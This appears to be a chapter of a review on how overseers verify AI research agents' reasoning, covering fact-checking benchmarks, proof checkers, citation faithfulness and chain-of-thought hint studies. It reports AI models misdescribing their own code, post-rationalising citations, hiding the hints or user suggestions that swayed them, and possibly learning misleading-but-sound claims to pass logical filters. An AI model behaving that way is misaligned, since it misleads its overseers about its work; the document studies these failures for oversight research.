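SAFE's "logical" errors are closer to misread sources than to bad inferences. Because the passages must explicitly support every step, the checker would probably reject "Doctors should prefer drug B for all adults" for lack of a source, without judging the reasoning behind it. Kwon and colleagues also removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each dataset for which they could find no complete path from the passages to the answer, although a research agent often has to work without such a path.

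In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) examined an agent that does its own searching. People reviewed 500 of its runs on each of three question sets, with help from labels suggested by a language model. The agent made no errors in 45.2% of runs on the easiest set and 6.2% on the hardest. On one set, more than half of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained a faulty step, which checking only the final answer would have missed.

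Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini was usually right when it reported an error, but it caught only 32% to 62% of the errors. Their tool, GraphRail, turns the question, the retrieved pages and the reasoning into short statements and compares them using fixed rules. It caught 85% to 98% of the errors, but probably because it flagged nearly everything. On the hardest set, about 94% of the runs contained an error, and about 94% of GraphRail's flags were right. On the easiest set, 55% of the runs contained an error, and 56% to 58% of the flags were right. If the scores count whole runs, as seems likely, a program that flagged every run would have done almost as well.

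### Arguments in full reports

Research reports rarely number the steps of their arguments, and they often leave some steps unstated. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the assumption that connects evidence to a claim. In the drug report, the evidence is a trial in patients aged 18 to 60, the claim is that doctors should prefer drug B for all adults, and the unstated warrant is that older patients respond the same way. An overseer has to state the warrant before anyone can judge it.

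*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) used Toulmin's model to test deep research reports. Experts compared two reports on the same question using eight criteria, including whether the evidence was sufficient, whether the reports stated their warrants, and whether they limited their conclusions properly. The test assesses the quality of the argument but not the accuracy of the facts, which needs separate checks.

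The amount of evidence needed and the steps a writer can leave out depend on the question, so the researchers had a language model turn the general criteria into specific things to look for in each pair of reports. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.37 without criteria to 0.67 with the general criteria, and only slightly further, to 0.71, with the specific ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

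AI judges did not reliably agree with the experts. The researchers counted a judge's verdict as correct only if it matched the experts' preference regardless of which report appeared first. GPT-5 was correct in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the source of the questions. A model that the researchers trained for the task did slightly better, at 73% to 75%.

The judges could also miss a fault in the reasoning by correcting it as they read. When Zhao and colleagues damaged the warrants in a report, OpenAI's o3 was relatively likely to prefer the damaged version. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length supply the missing link themselves. An overseer can guard against this by asking the judge to quote the sentence that connects the evidence to the conclusion, or to report the link as missing if there is none.

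### Proof checkers

Software can check an inference with certainty if the argument is in a formal language, which has exact rules for what follows from what. Lean is a proof checker that works this way. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program at its core accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A fluent or plausible explanation doesn't affect the result. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

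Researchers have tried to extend this method to ordinary prose. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check an argument one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into formal logic.
2. A program called a solver tests whether the earlier statements entail the step or contradict it.
3. If they do neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source documents or common sense.
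4. The solver tests the step again with the new premise.

In their example, the step to be checked is the inference that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this from the year of birth alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes. The system marks a step "ungrounded" if it can't find a suitable premise, and "untranslatable" if it can't put the step into formal logic.

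The system passed only 45.2% of the arguments about rule puzzles, 25.3% of those about biomedical questions and 15.2% of those about tax law. Yet 76% to 81% of the answers were correct, so it rejected many arguments that led to a correct answer. A pass was more informative than a rejection, since 84% to 94% of the answers whose arguments passed were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translation, and more arguments would probably pass with a newer model.

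When Feng and colleagues did not let the model add premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all the arguments that passed therefore relied on premises the writer had left out. An AI judge decided whether the added premises were acceptable. The solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, whose reliability depends on the judge.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) check each derivation separately, so that one bad translation does not make the whole argument unusable. Their software discards derivations that it can't prove, and uses the rest only when the language model has answered "uncertain". Across four sets of logic problems and five models, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. They caution that a proof holds only for the translation, which may differ in meaning from the original sentence.

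Most research reports would be much harder to translate than logic problems. Words such as "prefer" and "promising" have no exact definition until someone supplies one. The evidence in a report also tends to make its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. A trial of 2,000 patients can give good grounds for choosing a drug, but it can't prove that the drug will work for the next patient.

A further difficulty is that new evidence can undermine a conclusion even if the original reasoning was sound. A doctor who prefers drug B may have to change her mind after reading about a third trial with worse results. In standard formal logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more premises.

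A translator could make the drug report pass a proof checker by adding the premise that whatever holds at ages 18 to 60 holds for all adults. The software would then accept a bad argument, but the assumption would be in writing, where a specialist could reject it. A valid argument from true premises can also mislead a reader, and no proof checker is designed to detect that.

### When the evidence is the AI's own code

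An AI that analyses data often supplies its own evidence by writing a program and reporting the result. An overseer then has to check whether the program calculates what the AI claims it does. VeriGraph, the data analysis system built by Jin and colleagues, confirms that a reported value came from the code, but the AI can still describe that value incorrectly.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) measured how often this happens in risk prediction. One of their cases is a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports about children to investigate. The workers need to know how likely a child is to be reported again within six months if they don't investigate. They can't read this directly from past records, because some families were investigated and given services, which may have reduced the risk.

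Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 children whose records look alike. Workers investigated 80 of them, and 16 of those had another report. Of the 20 they did not investigate, 10 had another report. A program that learns from all 100 will predict a risk of 26%. Without an investigation, the risk is 50%, so the program makes these children look much safer than they are.

In the researchers' notation, *X* stands for what the records say about a child, *T* is 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they did not, and *Y* is the recorded outcome. *Y*(0) is the outcome the child would have without an investigation. The program that learns from every record estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average recorded outcome for children with the features *X*. The hotline needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], and under certain assumptions

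E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

A program can therefore estimate the right quantity by learning only from the children whom workers did not investigate. The main assumption is that, among children with the same records, workers' decisions to investigate were unrelated to underlying risk. The data must also include some uninvestigated children of every kind for which the hotline needs a prediction.

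Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write such programs for child welfare, healthcare and job training, and an AI judge compared the code with the models' explanations. They counted a response as misleading if it claimed to estimate the intended quantity but either the code estimated something else or the explanation described the code inaccurately. One model's explanation said its program would rank cases by their risk if they were not investigated, but the program was trained on both investigated and uninvestigated cases.

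Three of the prompts explained in plain language how past decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions. With these prompts, 8.1% of responses from the six initial models were misleading (131 of 1,619), compared with 0.15% from five newer frontier models (2 of 1,350). Without this guidance, the rate was 3.8% for the initial models and 1.1% for the newer ones.

Most of the improvement with guidance came from better code, which left fewer errors to misdescribe. The frontier models wrote a suitable program in 1,345 of 1,350 cases, while roughly 36% of the initial models' programs estimated the wrong quantity. About 22% of those came with a misleading claim. The frontier models' five wrong programs are too few to show whether their wrong programs come with misleading claims less often.

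The responses without guidance are a better test of candour, because the frontier models still wrote 296 unsuitable programs. At most 5 of these, or 1.7%, came with a misleading claim, compared with about 4% for the initial models. The frontier models often pointed out the problem themselves. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, they acknowledged that past decisions affected the outcomes but did not correct for this in the code. In most of those responses, they also warned that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without an investigation.

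An overseer who reads such a warning knows not to use the program as it stands. Without the warning, an overseer reading the code would have to notice which records the program learns from, and one running it would see plausible predictions with no sign of an error. The researchers judged the code by reading it and did not run it.

Even a suitable program depends on its assumptions, and the models seldom stated them. When the prompt told them to use only untreated cases, the initial models named an assumption in 2.4% of their suitable responses and the frontier models in 21.1%. If hotline workers had noticed danger signs that never reached the records, the children they chose not to investigate would be safer than investigated children with similar records. A program that used only the uninvestigated cases would then underestimate risk, even if its code matched its description.

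## Accurate sources used for false or misleading conclusions

A claim can cite a real study, report its result correctly and still be false. Many fact-checking organisations have verdicts between "true" and "false" that can cover such cases. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 fact-checked claims and mapped the verdicts to five labels. PolitiFact's "half-true", for instance, became "Partly False/Misleading". That label covers both partly false claims and accurate claims that create a false impression, so an overseer can't tell from it whether to correct a fact or the reasoning.

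Automated systems sometimes drop the "misleading" category. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) tested an automatic fact-checker on 5,000 claims from the FACTors dataset and counted the 632 labelled "misleading" as false.

### The missing premise

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, devised a way to write out the faulty reasoning. They treat the false claim as the conclusion of an argument with two kinds of premise. The accurate premise is something the cited study does support. The fallacious premise is an unstated assumption that joins the study to the claim, and an argument may need several. If *P* is the accurate premise, *F* the set of fallacious premises and *c* the false claim, then

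*P* ⇏ *c*, but *P* ∪ *F* ⇒ *c*

The arrow means "strongly supports" rather than "proves". In Toulmin's terms, a fallacious premise is a bad warrant.

One of their cases is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it dates from 2005 and found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus. That is the accurate premise. But the researchers had infected cells in a laboratory, and the virus was SARS-CoV-1, an earlier relative of the one that causes COVID-19. The claim follows only with three further premises:

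1. A drug that works in cell cultures also works in people.
2. A drug that works against SARS-CoV-1 also works against the COVID-19 virus.
3. Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect as chloroquine.

The first is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The other two are false equivalences.

Someone who reads only that "chloroquine reduced infection of the coronavirus" can't see any of this. The sentence is accurate and would pass a support check, and concluding from it that chloroquine is a cure seems like a small step. The reader sees the gap after learning about the cells and the older virus. Software that looks for fallacies in a claim's wording will therefore miss this kind of fallacy, because the evidence of the fault is in the study.

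The person who made the claim may not have believed any of the three premises, and may have skimmed the paper without noticing the cell cultures. Glockner and colleagues reconstruct what someone who knew all the relevant parts of the study would have to assume to make the claim. A checker can work this out without knowing what the claimant was thinking.

Sometimes the cited study contradicts the claim. One claim was that spike proteins produced by RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels, but the cited study concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage. The researchers call this a fallacy of exclusion, because the source seems to support the claim only if the reader ignores part of it. This is the most common fallacy in their data, partly because annotators also used the label when no other fitted.

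### Can models name it?

The Missci dataset is based on articles from HealthFeedback, an organisation that works with scientists to review health claims. Three annotators used the articles to reconstruct 184 arguments, mostly about COVID-19. The arguments contained 435 reasoning gaps, each needing a fallacious premise to bridge it. On average, a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument. Annotators agreed only moderately on the type of fallacy, scoring 0.52 out of 1, because the types overlap. For example, one claim took a study's finding of harm from the virus's spike protein and applied it to vaccines. A checker could say that the claim treats two different proteins as equivalent or that it uses "spike protein" ambiguously, and Missci accepts both answers.

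In the main test, a model received the claim, the accurate premise and one relevant fact about the study, such as its use of cell cultures. It had to write the missing premise and choose one of nine fallacy types. GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was right for 31.7% of the reasoning gaps, compared with 22.3% for Llama 2 and 13.1% for random guessing.

GPT-4 was better at stating the bad assumption than at classifying it. From a manual review of 240 answers, the researchers estimate that the premise it stated connected the evidence to the conclusion in 67% or 87% of cases, depending on the prompt. The estimate for Llama 2 was at most 23%. A clear statement of the bad assumption matters more to an overseer than its label.

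This test was easier than real checking, because the relevant facts came from articles written to explain the fault to non-experts. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a follow-up dataset, MissciPlus, that replaced those facts with passages from the studies themselves. The passage on chloroquine describes infected "Vero E6 cells" and drug concentrations, but doesn't mention that nobody had tested the drug on people.

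GPT-4 Turbo identified 33.2% of the gaps with its best prompt when given the simplified facts, and at best 25.2% when given the original passages. The software that matched the model's answers to the annotators' was about 80% accurate and gave no credit for valid faults the annotators had not listed, so the real scores may be higher. But the researchers had already picked out the relevant passages. When search software had to find them in the whole paper, the best program's top-ranked passage exposed a gap in 65% of cases.

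Later work has improved the classification. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) used GPT-5 to write hundreds of artificial fallacies based on the studies in Missci's development set, then trained small models on them. The best of these, Mistral Small 3.2, reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 when given the missing premise and asked to classify it, compared with GPT-4's best score of 0.682 in the original Missci paper. After training, Llama 2 13B improved greatly overall but got worse at recognising false equivalence, which accounts for two of the three errors in the hydroxychloroquine claim. Poliakov and Shvai did not test whether the models could write the missing premise themselves.

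### When the study makes a false claim look true

An overseer usually has to decide whether anything is wrong before identifying the fallacy. In the MissciPlus paper, Glockner and colleagues gave fact-checking models the false claims along with passages from the cited studies. The models labelled 37% to 56% of the false claims as supported, even though they were 82% to 91% accurate on the datasets they had trained on.

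General-purpose language models did worse with the passages than without them. GPT-4 labeled 3.6% of the false claims as true without the passages and 27.4% with them. For Llama 3, the share rose from 8.3% to 44.4%.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three of them on 84 false claims from MissciPlus. The table gives the share of claims each model called incorrect, with the share it called correct in brackets. In most of the remaining cases, the model answered that there was not enough information.

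| Model | No study | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% (7.5%) | 32.5% (20.6%) | 74.6% (15.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% (12.7%) | 19.8% (32.1%) | 44.6% (38.6%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% (4.8%) | 39.7% (30.6%) | 73.4% (23.8%) |

The fall in the first figure overstates the problem, because "not enough information" is a defensible answer if the question is whether a particular study establishes a claim. GPT-5 gave that answer 46.8% of the time with the short prompt. The figures in brackets measure failure better. Giving a model the study at least doubled the share of false claims it accepted, whichever prompt it had.

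The models may have rejected so many claims without seeing the study partly because they remembered HealthFeedback's reviews, which are public and could have been in the training data. The models also rejected most of ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, but that is a small sample. An overseer checking a new claim cannot assume that the model has already read a correction of it.

The test was also limited because every claim in it was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. This is a real risk with prompts that tell a model to look for errors. In preliminary experiments for MissciPlus, language models asked to identify fallacies reported them in 85% to 99% of the false claims and in 78% to 99% of a set of true ones.

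When the 2026 models did reject a claim, Ghafoor and colleagues compared the models' explanations with those of HealthFeedback's reviewers. They broke each explanation into lines of reasoning, one per type of fallacy. Only 10% to 19% matched the reviewers' reasoning, but many of the others were valid alternatives, and the researchers accepted 80% to 87% in total. That figure may be too high, because the same three models judged the alternatives, and the researcher who rechecked the evidence knew which model had written what. Still, like GPT-4's results on Missci, it suggests that models can often explain a bad inference once they have recognised it, but are less reliable at recognising it.

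### A claim with every part supported

Eldifrawi and colleagues' fact-checker, CAAFC, splits a claim into parts, retrieves evidence with Google's AI search and checks each part. The claim passes if the evidence supports every part. One test claim was that living standards fell under "the last government" and that people were worse off at the end of it than at the beginning. According to the retrieved evidence, Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said this in December 2024. The evidence also included a note from Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, that he had not made clear which period or measure he meant.

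The statistics in the evidence, however, were all about Canada. They showed a fall in Canadian output per person between 2020 and 2024, and over two similar periods. Gemma 3, the model running the system, marked both parts of the claim as supported and the whole claim as true. In Missci's terms, the missing premise is that British living standards moved in the same way as Canadian ones. (A shorter version of the example in the same paper words the claim as one about Canada, but the longer version names Starmer as the speaker.)

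The dataset also labelled the claim true, so Gemma's verdict counted as correct. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the claim unverifiable, which counted as an error. Eldifrawi and colleagues suggest that larger models may over-analyse. Yet GPT-OSS-120B raised the same doubt about the period and measure as Full Fact, and its explanation also accepted the Canadian figures.

Restoring the context would probably have exposed the mistake. If the first part had read "Living standards in Britain fell under the government that left office in 2024", a checker comparing it with the evidence would have had to notice the wrong country. The system's reported accuracy of 91.9% on FACTors doesn't show how often such mistakes occur, and it was measured after the researchers had removed 245 claims on which three models agreed with one another but not with the label.

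### Sound conclusions that mislead

The claims in Missci are false. Logic-based checking has more difficulty with conclusions that are logically sound, meaning they follow strictly from true premises, but still mislead readers. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that systems which translate claims into formal logic will regularly approve such conclusions.

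Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. In formal logic, any statement *A* entails "*A* or *B*", whatever *B* is, because "or" requires only one of the two to be true. A proof checker would therefore accept the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for France or some other European countries. But people who hear "*A* or *B*" tend to conclude that each is possible. They would think that other countries may also face higher tariffs, which the verified fact gives no reason to believe.

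The paper gives several examples of this kind, all derived from the same fact:

| Valid conclusion | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries. | Tariffs may go up for the other countries. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up. | They may not go up. |
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up. | A fall in interest rates would prevent the increase. |

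The third conclusion is valid because, in standard logic, "if *P*, then *A*" is true whenever *A* is true. In ordinary speech, though, "if" suggests that the outcome depends on the condition.

Chan and colleagues worry that a fact-checker will verify odd "or" statements made by others, not that the fact-checker will invent them.

Their remedy, "claim expansion", uses a language model's familiarity with how people talk. The model lists the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the logical system checks each one. The claim's score is the share of those inferences that the verified facts support. For the first tariff claim, a model might list four:

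1. Tariffs will go up for at least one European country.
2. Tariffs for France may go up.
3. Tariffs for other European countries may go up.
4. The decision on which countries will be affected is still open.

The verified fact supports the first two, so the claim would score 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The same method could help with the drug report. Suppose the agent dropped its recommendation and wrote only that, in a trial of 2,000 people, fewer patients went to hospital on drug B than on drug A. The sentence is accurate, but a 75-year-old reader may infer that drug B would be better for her. If the model listed that inference, a checker would find nothing in either paper to support it. Smoothing is different because a checker can see it in the wording of the conclusion.

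Chan and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that a system could keep the test of soundness and add a second test. They reply that requiring claims to pass both tests would rule out many reasonable statements. For example, people sensibly infer from "the Fed may raise interest rates" that it may not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Rejecting only claims that fail both tests would let the misleading tariff claims through, since they are sound.

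The second objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer blunt assertions to compound sentences. The reply is that an AI system optimised to get past a logical filter could learn to write sound but misleading claims, whatever human authors prefer.

Third, the system could show users its derivation and let them decide. But many users would not read a formal proof or notice what was misleading about the result. If they asked a language model to read it for them, they would again depend on a model to recognise the misleading inference.

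The reply to the first objection also creates a problem for the remedy. If a verified source says only that the Fed may raise rates, a claim that repeats this accurately may lead readers to infer that the Fed might not raise them. The logical system cannot derive that inference, so the claim would score lower even though readers understood it correctly. Like FActScore, the method also weights every item equally, so one dangerous inference could go unnoticed among nine harmless ones.

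Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may list irrelevant or socially biased inferences, and they suggest discounting low-confidence ones. They also warn that training models to follow formal logic strictly could weaken the models' grasp of ordinary meaning, which the method needs. Their position paper reports no experiment. Its examples rest on established research into how people interpret words such as "or" and "if", but the paper doesn't measure how often logic-based fact-checkers approve misleading claims or whether claim expansion would catch them.

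### Accurate vaccine stories that fact-checkers did not flag

The best evidence that accurate statements can mislead on a large scale comes from news written by people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. The links date from January to March 2021, when the vaccines were first becoming available.

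The researchers defined a story's impact by both how many people saw it and how much it changed their minds. To measure persuasion, they ran experiments with 18,725 participants, testing how vaccine headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of every link in the set, then combined the predictions with how many people saw each link on Facebook, which had about 233 million US users.

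Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view than unflagged ones. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. But far more people saw unflagged stories that were accurate but suggested that the vaccines were dangerous, many of them from mainstream news outlets. One of the most viewed links was a true report in a reputable newspaper about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), it had tens of millions of views, several times as many as all the flagged COVID-19 links combined.

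That report would pass a support check, because the doctor had received the vaccine and had died. Readers who concluded that the vaccine was dangerous had to add their own premise, such as that the vaccine caused the death or that such deaths were common enough to outweigh the protection.

Allen and colleagues estimate that the unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions among US Facebook users by 2.3 percentage points, 46 times the effect of the flagged ones. By Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, the unflagged stories led about 3 million people to go without a vaccine they might otherwise have had.

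The experiments are good evidence that headlines can change what people say they intend to do. The totals are less certain, because they depend on a model's predictions for thousands of headlines and on the assumption that people respond on Facebook as they do in an experiment. The figure of 3 million also depends on an assumption about how many people act on their intentions. The 46-fold difference does not show that flagging falsehoods is useless, since flagging may be one reason so few people saw them. The study covered one subject, one platform and three months, and it did not test answers written by AI.

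Flagging accurate stories would be hard to justify, and Allen and colleagues say there is no straightforward way to balance free expression with preventing harm. Sometimes adding one more fact would help. Allen gives the example of a popular story before the 2020 US election about discarded military ballots, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The headline was accurate but left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

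## Whether the cited evidence produced the conclusion

The checks described so far compare a finished answer with its sources, but they do not show how the AI arrived at that answer. The AI may produce an answer from memory, or from a hint in the user's question, and then look for a source that fits. The source can fully support the answer even if it had no part in producing it.

### Correct and faithful citations

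Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one. A faithful citation meets three conditions:

1. The document is one that the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document had a causal effect on the claim.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the model retrieves a document stating that Berlin is the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. The citation is faithful if the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it. If the answer came from the model's training and the model cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Comparing the answer with the source can't distinguish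 these cases, because the answer and citation are the same in both. A model that cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin" is also post-rationalising, but checking whether the document supports the answer would catch that.

The researchers tested for post-rationalisation by adding misleading text. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers, and real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer:

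1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as a name, onto the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the same phrase.

In one case, the model cited an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address as evidence that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The article had nothing to do with the film, but the researchers had added the actor's name to the end.

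The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random article, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures exclude the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original phrase did not reappear.

The paper's summary states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The test shows that matching words can be enough to produce a citation, but not that the model ignored the documents it cited the first time. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the real sources, as it did in the *Rocky* case.

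Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only by replacing the real source. In one answer, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. The model switched citations this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

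Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited each passage with nothing planted in it. This comparison matters most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the planted words appear to work 79% to 90% of the time. But the model cited the same passages 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages it cited. If only a citation for the right sentence counts, the rate is 11% to 20%.

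The model may have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions rather than post-rationalising. The prompt required it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words the researchers had added. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this was the case.

### Removing or altering a document

A more direct test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for judging the result. A piece of information that points to an answer is influential if the model gives that answer with the information present, but in at most one of four reruns without it. It is non-influential if the model gives a different answer even with the information present, or gives the same answer in at least three of the four reruns. If the model gives the same answer in exactly two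 reruns, the test is inconclusive.

An overseer could apply the rule to the drug report by rerunning the agent four times without the trial paper. If the agent still recommends drug B for all adults in three or four of those runs, the paper made no measurable difference, even though the report presents it as the evidence.

Altering a document can reveal evidence that the agent ignored. The overseer could edit the dosage study so that 300 of 1,000 older patients on drug B went to hospital instead of 200. If the agent still recommends drug B for all adults, the results in older patients are not affecting its advice.

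In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used alterations to explain odd behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and these names misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

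These tests have limits. A document can strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway, so Zhou and colleagues caution that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the answer depends on at least one of them. The input names also show that influence is not a sign of good reasoning.

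Removing a document also leaves the model with a different set of documents, which can mislead it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test of six models on difficult search questions. With no search tool, the models found the right answer at least once in four attempts for 26.1% of questions on average. When they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, the figure fell to 6.2%. If the models had relied on memory and used search only to confirm their answers, they should have done about as well as before. The remaining documents probably drew them away from answers they already knew.

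Other evidence suggests that search agents guess first. In the same study, more than half of the agents' queries used information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. People with a hypothesis search this way too, but when the agents found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

The number of reruns is another obstacle. Gemini Deep Research cited about 39 documents per report in the SmoothScore study. Generating four reports without each one would take 156 more reports, so an overseer would have to limit the test to the few documents that the main conclusion rests on.

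### Asking the model what it used

This would be easier to check if models reported what had influenced them. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models 1,708 questions, each containing a tentative suggestion from the user, and told the models to end by naming any information their answer depended on. The table shows how often five of these models named the suggestion.

| Model | When it was influential | When it was not |
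|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

The users' suggestions seldom swayed the leading models, and they swayed Claude Opus 5.5 in only 126 cases. When a suggestion did sway a model, the model usually didn't tell the user. GPT-5 mini's statements were hardly more useful, because it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had.

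Small models made a similar mistake with search results. Qwen3-8B credited a result in 94% of the cases where the result had changed its answer and in 49% of those where it had not. Training on examples labelled by the removal test can help. After Zhou and colleagues trained this model that way, it credited influential user suggestions 68% of the time, up from 6%, but false credits also rose from 1% to 10%.

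Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may be able to read it. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the model, researchers add a hint to a question and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

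Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints pointed to wrong answers and changed the models' answers 10,276 times. According to an AI judge, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints stating that the model had previously chosen the hinted answer.

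The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its 2025 figure, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge was more generous, though the model may also have changed. With a second automatic classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%. It is also uncertain what a mention proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer against it.

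People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of Young's reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Does it matter how the conclusion arose?

An overseer might reasonably not care whether the cited evidence produced the conclusion. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the AI guessed the theorem first, and scientists often start with a hunch and look for evidence later. If the sources support the claims and the conclusion follows, it seems irrelevant that the model reached the conclusion before it read the sources.

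This is right about proofs, because everything that bears on their validity is on the page. A conclusion about the world also depends on evidence that the writer may have left out, and a writer who began with the answer has had more opportunity to select evidence that supports it. How a model arrived at its answer also matters when it agrees with the user. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the agreement is evidence for the user's answer only if the model would have given that answer anyway.

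A further reply is that an overseer who knows the real basis of one answer can predict the next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how well models' own explanations serve this purpose. They gave other models an answer from the model under test and had them predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

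Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The model's own explanation therefore carried information about how it decides, beyond a plausible case for the answer.

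But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An overseer who checked only the first argument could have found it sound and wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course again.

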